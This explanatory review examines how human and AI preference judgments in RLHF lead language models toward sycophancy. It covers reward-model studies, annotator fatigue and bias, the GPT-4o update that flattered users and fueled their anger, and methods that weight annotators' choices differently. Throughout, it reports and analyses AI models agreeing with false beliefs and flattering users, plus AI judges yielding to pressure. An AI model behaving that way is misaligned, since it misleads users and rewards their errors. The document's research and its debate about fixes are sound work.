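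AI judges chose the sycophantic versions about 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing human annotators with AI judges could therefore make the problem worse, depending partly on the grading instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users even when they were factually wrong. The researchers trained a small model on each of 20 such rubrics, and on 20 others that rewarded the opposite values. Models trained on the original rubrics endorsed unwarranted claims 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite ones. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to cause sycophancy. Values chosen at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

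### Mistakes that annotators share or cannot detect

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Crowd workers then chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that argued for it. To make the second answer as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five people judged each pair, without internet access.

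The raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. None of them was the user who held the belief, so they had no pride to protect. Some may have wanted to support the user anyway, but the effect of difficulty suggests that many were persuaded of the claim or already believed it.

The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Much of the appeal of the sycophantic answers may therefore have come from their detailed arguments rather than from agreeing with the user.

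### From annotators' choices to a learned reward

Shapira and colleagues worked out when choices like these produce a reward model that favors agreement. They start from a prompt that contains a false belief and divide the language model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that don't, called correcting answers. A mixed pair has one of each. If P is the probability that annotators choose the agreeing answer in a given pair, then:

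mixed-pair statistic = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

The statistic is the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. The average covers all mixed pairs, weighted by how often the model would write each answer before RLHF.

Under the earlier assumptions, including that the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing answers exactly when this statistic is positive. This is because, at β = 1, the log-odds for each pair equal the agreeing answer's score minus the correcting answer's score, so their average over the pairs is the average reward gap between the two groups.

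Average log-odds can favor one kind of answer even when the other kind wins more often. Suppose nine in ten answers that agree with the user beat any correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so obviously wrong that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win about 54% of mixed pairs, but their average log-odds are −0.09 because the few lopsided losses outweigh the many narrow wins. The learned reward therefore slightly favors correction.

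The result is weaker when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong about the annotators. Shapira and colleagues gave a four-answer example in which the statistic is 0.32 but the learned reward gap is −0.07. They also proved that the gap must be positive if the statistic is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. For instance, if every win probability for a mixed pair lies between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, any statistic above about 0.22 guarantees a reward for agreement.

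Annotators' bias toward agreement with the user depends on the prompt. If one user calls a policy a disaster and another calls it a triumph, annotators may favor responses that agree with each of them. A dataset with equal numbers of prompts from each side would not cancel the bias, because the reward model can learn to give higher scores to responses that agree with the user.

### How optimization magnifies the gap

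The learned reward does nothing until training uses it. In the idealized form of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training reweights the answers that the model would already have written:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(optimization strength × reward)

Suppose the model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. After training with an optimization strength (β) of 1, the model agrees 41% of the time. With a β of 4, it agrees 76% of the time. The same reward gap has a larger effect on behavior when optimization is stronger.

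The increase in agreement also depends on how often the model agrees with the user before training. A model that starts at 1% would reach only 1.6% at a strength of 1, because training has little to amplify when the model almost never writes sycophantic answers.

When scores vary within each group, the average gap determines the direction of change only under weak optimization. Stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are excellent, score 3. Agreeing answers score 0.85 higher on average, and optimization at strength 1 raises the agreement rate from 30% to 37%. At strength 2, the rate falls to 13% because training favors the few excellent corrections. The reverse can also happen if a few sycophantic answers score extremely well.

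Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects of this kind in practice. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model reduced the repetition of mistakes. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed to it.

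### Testing reward models on false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement with the user. Their prompts were trivia and other factual questions in which the user either added a wrong guess or challenged a previous answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct them. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers.

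Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

This error rate is worrying, but it is weak evidence that annotators prefer agreement. A reward model without factual knowledge or a bias toward agreement would still score the agreeing answers higher about half the time. The reward models did so less often, and some of their mistakes may have come from gaps in factual knowledge. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may also have produced different styles of answer, and they did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asked for the chatbot's favorite color and guessed blue.

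They then tested whether these scores predicted the effect of optimization. A different language model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best one, a method called best-of-N sampling. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favored agreement, and less likely on prompts where it had favored correction.

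The result is unsurprising, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the test does show that scores measured on one model's answers can predict what happens with another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction, which requires that training never make the model agree with a false belief more often than it did before. Many models would meet that condition, including one that had learned nothing from training, so they looked for the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. They measured closeness by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ.

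The solution is unique and simple. On prompts with a false belief, developers subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

penalty = ln(M(agree) / M(correct)) / optimization strength

M(agree) is the average of e^(optimization strength × reward) over the agreeing answers, and M(correct) is the same average over the correcting answers. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero, because training would already reduce sycophancy.

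In the example where every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher, the penalty is 0.5 at any strength, and the model continues to agree 30% of the time. In the example with a few excellent corrections, the penalty is 0.33 at a strength of 1 and zero at a strength of 2. Every agreeing answer to a prompt loses the same amount, so the penalty does not change how the reward ranks answers within the agreeing group or within the correcting group. Training can still improve clarity and other qualities within each group.

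The condition prevents an increase in sycophancy but does not remove what was already there. The penalty also requires a developer to know which user beliefs are false and which answers agree with them. Users often imply their beliefs rather than state them, and it can be hard to tell a neutral answer from a gentle endorsement. A language model in training may also learn to agree with the user in ways the detector misses. And a penalty on one feature can shift training toward another. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, for example, a length penalty made a model more confident.

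Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, because calculating a separate one for each prompt would take too much computation. They did not train a model with it, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. It is not yet known whether the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

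### When users rate answers to their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes rewards and models more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Their reasoning concerns annotators who share a mistaken belief stated in the prompt. Suppose 20% of people believe that muscle turns into fat, and that believers choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time while everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 40% of the time if randomly chosen annotators judge the pair, but 80% of the time if the users who stated the belief do. The log-odds of it winning rise from −0.41 to 1.39, so the learned reward favors agreement instead of correction.

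A wish for support could have the same effect, since people probably mind being corrected more than seeing a stranger corrected. Confirming the conjecture would therefore not show which motive was responsible.

A direct test would have the people who wrote the prompts and other people judge the same pairs of answers, but neither Shapira and colleagues nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran one. The large margin for invalid moral claims in Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, fits the conjecture. But Arena also differs from the other datasets in its users, instructions and models, so the comparison is only indirect evidence.

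*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people rate sycophantic chatbots. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict described on Reddit, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either took the writer's side or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

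In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, which is a reason to doubt that the higher ratings reflected better advice.

The effect on quality ratings was no larger in the second experiment, which suggests that a personal stake does not make people much fonder of agreement. However, the two experiments differed in too many ways for a clean comparison, and people in the first were asked to imagine the conflict as their own. The second experiment may also overstate the appeal of sycophancy. The researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may have been avoiding harsh criticism.

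Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a fairer alternative, randomly assigning 200 people to discuss policies such as a four-day workweek with one of four versions of the same model. One was the default, two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful.

The objective version did much better when users pressed it to accept wrong answers. In a separate test of truthfulness, its final accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. But people gave it lower average ratings on five-point scales, with 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. It also scored lower on respect than the other three versions.

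People did not rate the model higher when it was made more sycophantic than the default. The default already agreed with users often, so people may want a certain amount of agreement and gain nothing from more. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it. If tone was the problem, people might rate a warmer correction as highly as agreement.

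Another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), was closer to a pairwise comparison because people had to choose. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 500 people picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. This suggests they were rewarding support, not factual agreement. Annotators might choose differently if asked which advice was more useful.

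People may not be able to correct for sycophancy just by being aware of it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot without changing its effect on them. A similar warning might lead annotators to rate flattery lower, but it might not help them notice when an answer had persuaded them of something false.

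### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

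OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

The people who wrote the prompts also gave these ratings, so the episode fits the conjecture about users who rate their own conversations. It does not test the conjecture, because the company did not compare these ratings with other people's. A thumbs-up is also not a pairwise comparison. The user has usually seen only one answer, without a correction beside it that might have changed their mind.

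*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of OpenAI's account, reports that offline evaluations before the release did not detect the problem. OpenAI had asked testers to focus on tone and style without telling them to look for sycophancy, and some of them felt that the model was slightly "off". Users in A/B tests, which give different people different versions of a product, responded well to the update, which persuaded OpenAI to release it. Much like the new reward signal, those tests measured users' immediate approval, so they were poorly suited to revealing that the model had learned to seek approval.

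## Fatigue, inattention and answers without a settled preference

Length, tone and agreement can sway annotators who are reading the answers. Near the end of a long session, an annotator may only skim them, and some pairs give even a fresh annotator little reason to prefer either answer. The software records a choice anyway. Whether these choices add noise or bias depends on how people choose when they have no real preference.

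### Random clicks and shortcuts

Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.5, so an attentive annotator with a β of 1 picks the short one 62.2% of the time. Sometimes the annotator is too tired to compare the answers and either clicks at random or follows a rule, such as "pick the longer one".

| Share of tired judgments | Short answer wins, random clicks | Short answer wins, length rule |
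|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 10% | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 59.8% | 49.8% |
| 30% | 58.6% | 43.6% |
| 50% | 56.1% | 31.1% |

Random clicks bring the result closer to even but never give the worse answer a majority. With the length rule, the worse answer wins a majority once about 20% of judgments follow the rule. If attentive annotators pick the better answer with probability P, this threshold is 1 − 1/(2P). It rises to about 43% for a reward gap of 2, so shortcuts reverse close comparisons first.

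The rule can also make tired annotators look more accurate. If the longer answer is better by 0.5, annotators choose it 69.8% of the time when a fifth of judgments follow the rule, compared with 62.2% when none do. A quality check whose correct answers tend to be longer would therefore favor annotators who had stopped reading.

Random clicking resembles a lower β, but how much lower depends on the reward gap. If 20% of clicks are random, the matching β is 0.79 for a gap of 0.5, 0.71 for a gap of 2 and 0.36 for a gap of 6. Random clicks are as common on obvious pairs as on close ones, so the better answer can never win more than 90% of the time, however large the gap. As with position bias, fitting a single β will therefore get some distances between scores wrong.

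A tired annotator might also keep pressing the same button, but randomizing the order of the responses averages out that position bias. Wu and Aji's crowd workers responded to length but missed major errors. They may have been using length as a shortcut, though nothing shows that they were tired.

### How much evidence there is

Direct evidence on fatigue in comparisons of AI text is scarce, and it does not show whether tired annotators click at random or follow a rule. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), for example, collected 4,200 pairwise judgments from 32 trained annotators and recorded in detail how they worked, but acknowledges that it did not formally survey their workload and fatigue.

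*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports a "quality degradation rate" of 0.08 per hour for five annotators who made simple either-or choices, compared with 0.03 for five others who used sliders to express support, opposition and doubt. Du never defines the quality measure, so the figures cannot be converted into a number of wrong choices. With five people per group, the difference could also be due to which annotators were in each group.

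In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared pairs of stories and then filled out a survey. Four reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their labels and two answered "maybe". The annotators' pace was also stable. These results are mildly reassuring, but people may not notice when they start taking shortcuts.

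The most detailed evidence comes from a different task, sentiment labeling. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers looked for "autopilot" by measuring runs of identical labels. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training round to 1.7–1.9 by the last two of seven batches.

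The trend was clear for only two of the three students, and inattention is not the only possible cause. If the tweets came in random order, perfectly attentive labeling would produce runs averaging about 1.6 labels, given the final dataset's mix of labels. A batch with fewer positive tweets would have longer runs.

The students' agreement also fell, from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The decline did not follow their speed, since they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement depended much more on how far apart in time they labeled the same tweet. It was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day passed between the first and last labels. The later batches overlapped with tests and deadlines, and the students spread them over more days. Changing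 standards or outside pressure could explain the decline as well as fatigue could.

Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, watched ten people label a chatbot's conversations in sessions of about 75 minutes. They mention signs of fatigue after an hour but give no measurements. Every participant completed more labels in the second 25-minute task than in the first, probably because of practice.

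Mortágua (2025) simulated annotator fatigue in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, but had to assume how large the effect was, having found no suitable data. Each simulated annotator loses either 2% or 4% of accuracy at the 50th label and again every 20 labels after that. By the 150th label, the total loss is 12% under the lower assumption and 24% under the higher one.

### When many annotators are in the same state

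Tired annotators can shift the result even without influencing one another. If 20% of judgments follow the length rule, the short answer loses the same 12.4 percentage points whether the annotators tire independently or all at once.

Shared conditions affect how much a developer can learn from the data. Annotators who work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material may shift their judgments in the same direction, so those judgments are not independent. In their paper on annotators under stress, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 annotators in groups of 200. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, the sample is only as informative as about 48 independent people. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

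Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's main proposal is that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgment and unconditional validation, especially to prompts about distress or loneliness. This hypothesis is untested. The documented strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the preferences of people who compare answers change in this way.

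The hypothesis is testable, however, because it predicts that an annotator's preference for validating answers will grow with exposure to distressing material. If the preference stayed stable within sessions, after accounting for prompt topics, that would count against the hypothesis. The test requires companies' records of what each annotator saw and when, which outside researchers usually cannot get.

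### Defending a choice they did not make

Even alert annotators may choose without a settled preference. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, workers saw the answer they had selected on a new page and were asked to give a reason for choosing it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that presented it as the person's choice. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for a failure to notice such a switch.

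Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps and missed or let pass the other 91%. One person had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, the page showed a confused answer that described Lucifer as a planet, and the person praised its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because each swap came after the person had chosen. The page also made swaps hard to spot, since it did not show the two answers side by side or give the letter of the chosen one. Some people may have noticed and assumed a glitch. AI raters sorted the written reasons by which answer they described:

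| Reason given after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 9.0% |
| Fitted the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Fitted the answer swapped in | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Many people remembered something about their original choice, since more than a third of the reasons still fitted it. But in a fifth of cases, people gave reasons for an answer they had rejected minutes or seconds earlier. A plausible written reason is therefore weak evidence that an annotator chose with care.

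Participants in Wu's study agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. Two annotators would agree that often if each independently picked the better answer about 67% of the time.

AI judges do not get tired, but their choices can be fragile too. Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had picked the answer they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, but some relied on their own written reasoning to catch the mistake. When Wu had the models answer with only a letter, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead openly disagreed, calling the other answer much better and urging the models to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

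### What random labels teach a reward model

Wu also randomly reversed some of the HH-RLHF labels and trained reward models on the result. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller of two models lost only 4.5 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered test pairs, but its scores moved much closer together. Reversing about 16% of labels halved the average gap. A lower β describes this flattening, which a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss.

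With half of the labels reversed, the choices contained no information about which answers people preferred. The reward model's scores were all close to zero, but longer answers still tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The labels could not have caused this, so the tendency probably came from the underlying language model or the training process. Random errors by annotators may therefore allow a reward model to favor longer answers even when the annotators do not. This was a small model, and a larger one might behave differently.

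### Opinions that people do not have yet

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on survey and decision research to argue that researchers should check whether annotators have a preference before deciding how to combine their answers.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their earlier and later answers on several issues were only weakly related. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can change results dramatically, but forced-choice comparisons don't offer it.

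A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. It can change with the wording of the question or the method of asking. People may choose one gamble over another but put a higher value on the one they rejected, or respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests: repeating a question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing answers to different questions about the same value. They applied the first two to existing ratings on scales that ran up to 100. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54.

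The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and four as signs of confusion or inattention, such as a score of 91 for a chatbot that had only repeated the prompt. The remaining case seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion. These labels are interpretations. For example, the researchers called every inconsistent rating of a greeting a non-attitude because they could not think of a reason to care about a greeting, but the person may have been comparing it with other replies.

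### What happens without the inconsistent annotators

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points. They conclude that inconsistent ratings tend toward permissiveness and are not just noise.

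The detailed results make the effect look smaller. The 13-point figure is the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, while using only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

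The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who considers some privacy questions harmless and others dangerous will give varied ratings, and may count as inconsistent for drawing a distinction that others missed. Random error could also lower the average rating if most prompts deserve high ratings, because the scale has more room below those ratings than above them.

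These were ratings of single items, not comparisons. Someone who rates everything 13 points lower than a colleague can still put any two items in the same order. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

Retests suggest that people's preferences are partly stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. Their choices were far from random, but the researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable to use for testing their reward model. Judgments can be steadier, as in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated how similar two answers were, then saw some pairs again much later in reverse order. No repeated rating moved by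 more than one point on a five-point scale. Different people often disagreed about the same pair, though, so disagreement between annotators does not mean that each of them lacks a settled view.

### Whether a preference made on the spot is still useful

A preference can be informative even if it did not exist before the comparison. Someone who picks answer A over B in 75% of contexts weakly prefers A, and the Bradley–Terry model can represent this preference as a reward gap of 1.10 at β = 1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument when the choice varies because different legitimate considerations come to mind.

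The contexts still have to be representative. Suppose an annotator picks a long answer 90% of the time when thinking about completeness and 20% of the time when thinking about brevity. If each consideration comes to mind half the time, the long answer wins 55% of comparisons. If the instructions mention "level of detail", so that completeness comes to mind 80% of the time, it wins 76%. That phrase raises the learned reward gap from 0.20 to 1.15, even though the annotator's choices under each consideration are unchanged.

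With non-attitudes, there is no weak preference to recover. If people without an opinion choose at random, they only pull the results toward an even split. If they choose the longer answer, they bias the results toward length, as the tired annotators in the first example do.

Repeated items can reveal random choices, and breaks and session limits can prevent some of them, but a consistent judgment isn't necessarily sound. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will pass every retest and swap test, while an attentive one who picks the better answer 62% of the time will change their choice on nearly half of the retests. Suppose the better answer is the shorter one, 20% of annotators always pick the longer one, and the rest pick the better one 62% of the time. If a consistency filter removes 30% of the attentive annotators, the share who always pick the longer answer rises to 26%, and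 the better answer's win rate falls from about 50% to 46%.

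## Letting the rationality weight vary

A consistency filter keeps an annotator or drops them. A gentler remedy is to keep every judgment but trust some more than others, by giving each its own β:

P(A over B) = logistic(βᵢ(r(A) − r(B)))

The subscript i can refer to the annotator, the question or the individual comparison. Researchers have tried all three, and in each case the hard part is finding out which judgments should get a high β.

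### By annotator

Suppose one annotator picks the better of two answers 88% of the time and another picks it 62% of the time. The log-odds are about 2.0 and 0.5. If both annotators respond to the same scores, the first annotator's β is four times the second's, whatever the reward gap is. Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, used this fact to estimate the scores and the annotators' βs together, without calibration data. The method recovers only the ratios between the annotators' βs, because choices alone do not fix the overall scale of β.

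This suits crowdsourcing, where some workers click at random to earn more per hour. Their β is near zero, and a worker who deliberately picked worse answers would have a negative β. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fitted the same model with an algorithm that held up well against random and adversarial workers. When ranking generative models, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference*, downweight or remove unreliable raters. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability and the probability that each label is correct, then weights each label by that probability in training.

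Without an answer key, though, these methods can estimate an annotator's reliability only from how well the shared scores predict that annotator's choices, and the other annotators largely determine those scores. Suppose that in pairs where the short answer is better, four annotators pick the long one 80% of the time and a fifth picks the short one 80% of the time. If β cannot be negative, the best fit to these choices scores the long answer higher and gives the fifth annotator a β of zero, so the choices of the only annotator who usually picks the better answer have no effect on the scores.

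Annotators' agreement on a pair is a similarly ambiguous clue. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that standard training treats pairs on which annotators disagree the same as unanimous ones. Disagreement is a reasonable sign of a close call, but annotators can also agree because they share a bias.

### By question

Someone who judges poems well may judge code badly. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) therefore let β depend on both the annotator and the pair. They simulated four annotators, each an expert on a different part of a robot-control task, and sent each comparison to the annotator with the highest β for it. A simulated walker trained this way reached a final reward of 890, compared with 259 when annotators were picked at random. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the reward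 rose from 396 to 756, but the results varied so much across five runs that the gain is uncertain.

The program was given every β in advance, but no developer has these values. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest inferring expertise from how much a person's answers to similar questions vary. Like a retest, this method would detect guessing but not a habit of always picking the longer answer.

Another option is to lower β for questions that are hard to judge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how likely an annotator's choice is to match their true preference. This likelihood can be estimated from signals such as a model's rating of the question's difficulty, or the annotator's clicks and time spent. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more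 weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

A rationality weight β that depends only on the question can change what the reward model learns from other pairs, even though it applies equally to votes on both sides and so doesn't change which answer wins a given pair. Suppose annotators compare short, accurate answers with long, inaccurate ones. They pick the accurate answer 80% of the time on easy questions, but only 10% of the time on equally many hard questions, where they cannot check the facts. If β is 1 for every question, a reward model that scores answers only on length and accuracy scores the long ones 0.20 higher, because the accurate ones win only 45% of the time overall. If β is 0.1 for the hard questions and still 1 for the easy ones, the model scores the accurate answers about 1.14 higher, on hard questions as well as easy ones.

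Letting the rationality weight vary depends on finding questions that annotators judge well, and response time is a poor indicator of that. Annotators may choose quickly because the better answer is obvious or because they read neither, and they may choose slowly because they are checking carefully or are confused.

### By comparison

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues gave every comparison its own β, which depends on the chosen answer as well as the question. One of their examples is a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People are told that Linda is outspoken and worries about discrimination, then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, though it cannot be more probable than the first. An annotator who picks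 the first has given a particularly useful answer, which would be wasted if every judgment about Linda received a low β.

An AI judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A logistic function turns this into a weight between 0 and 1:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how sharply β falls as D passes θ. For the larger of two datasets, the researchers used θ = 0.4 and k = 30. A choice with a D of 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95 and one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05, which comes close to keeping some labels and discarding the rest. The reward model trains on the comparisons with these values of β inside the logistic function, and its scores then guide the training of a language model.

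The researchers simulated the labels instead of collecting them from annotators. They took multiple-choice questions designed to elicit biases such as anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy, and reduced each to a sound answer and a biased one. Each question usually got three votes for the biased answer and one for the sound answer. The larger dataset, CogBias, had about 29,000 questions on 29 biases, and the smaller, BRU, had 205 questions on eight.

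With three biased labels for each sound one, models trained on CogBias with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0 answered only about 1.7% of test questions correctly. Giving each comparison a random β did no better. With β set by the judge, the figure was 67.6%. The same language model scored 42.4% before this training, and guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the models with a fixed β had learned to pick the biased answer almost every time. The researchers also varied the mix of labels:

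| Sound to biased labels | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Varying β gave 49.2% correct answers on BRU, compared with 9–10% for the fixed values. That test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the original language model was not statistically significant.

The gain from varying β depended on whether the judge could recognize the bias. For the 21 biases in CogBias where the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, varying β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points. For the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues note that even these nearly random judges did not make the results worse, but the share of correct answers was already close to zero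 with a fixed β and could hardly have fallen further.

The researchers also added noise to the judge's estimates until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. On average, the weights still favored the sound label more when the judge was right than they favored the biased label when the judge was wrong. This is limited evidence of robustness, because they recalculated the weights without training new models, and a sound label outnumbered three to one needs more than a small advantage in weight.

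For CogBias, the researchers also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its estimates for those. They chose θ and k by how well the results matched known answers on a validation set. After this calibration, the judge identified the biased answer in 82.2% of pairs, and the stronger judge they used for BRU did so in 98%. A developer with judges this good could train directly on their picks and ignore the simulated votes, but the researchers did not compare the two approaches.

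### When the weights change the winner

The results with a fixed β follow from the formula. When the vote is three to one, the majority's answer leads at any fixed β, because changing β only rescales its lead.

When β varies between votes, the text whose votes have the larger total β gets the higher score. At equal scores, each vote contributes half its β to the slope of the log-likelihood, in favor of the text it chose. The likelihood therefore rises as the text with the larger total moves ahead, and its only maximum lies in that direction.

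| Votes for the wrong answer | Votes for the right answer | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three, β = 1 | One, β = 1 | Wrong answer ahead by 1.10 |
| Three, β = 0.1 | One, β = 0.9 | Right answer ahead by 1.68 |
| Three, β = 0.4 | One, β = 0.6 | Wrong answer ahead by 1.49 |
| Three, β = 0.1 | None | Wrong answer ahead, with no limit |

In the third row, the judge correctly gives the sound vote more weight, but the biased votes still outweigh it by 1.2 to 0.6. The error is even larger than with equal weights, because at a lower β it takes a bigger gap to fit the same votes. In the last row, everyone is wrong, and no positive weight can reverse the result. Only other comparisons could, if the reward model generalized from them.

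The rule also explains why the judge has to consider the choice as well as the question. When Horter and colleagues based β on the question alone in BRU, every vote on a question had the same weight, so the majority won and accuracy fell to 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β.

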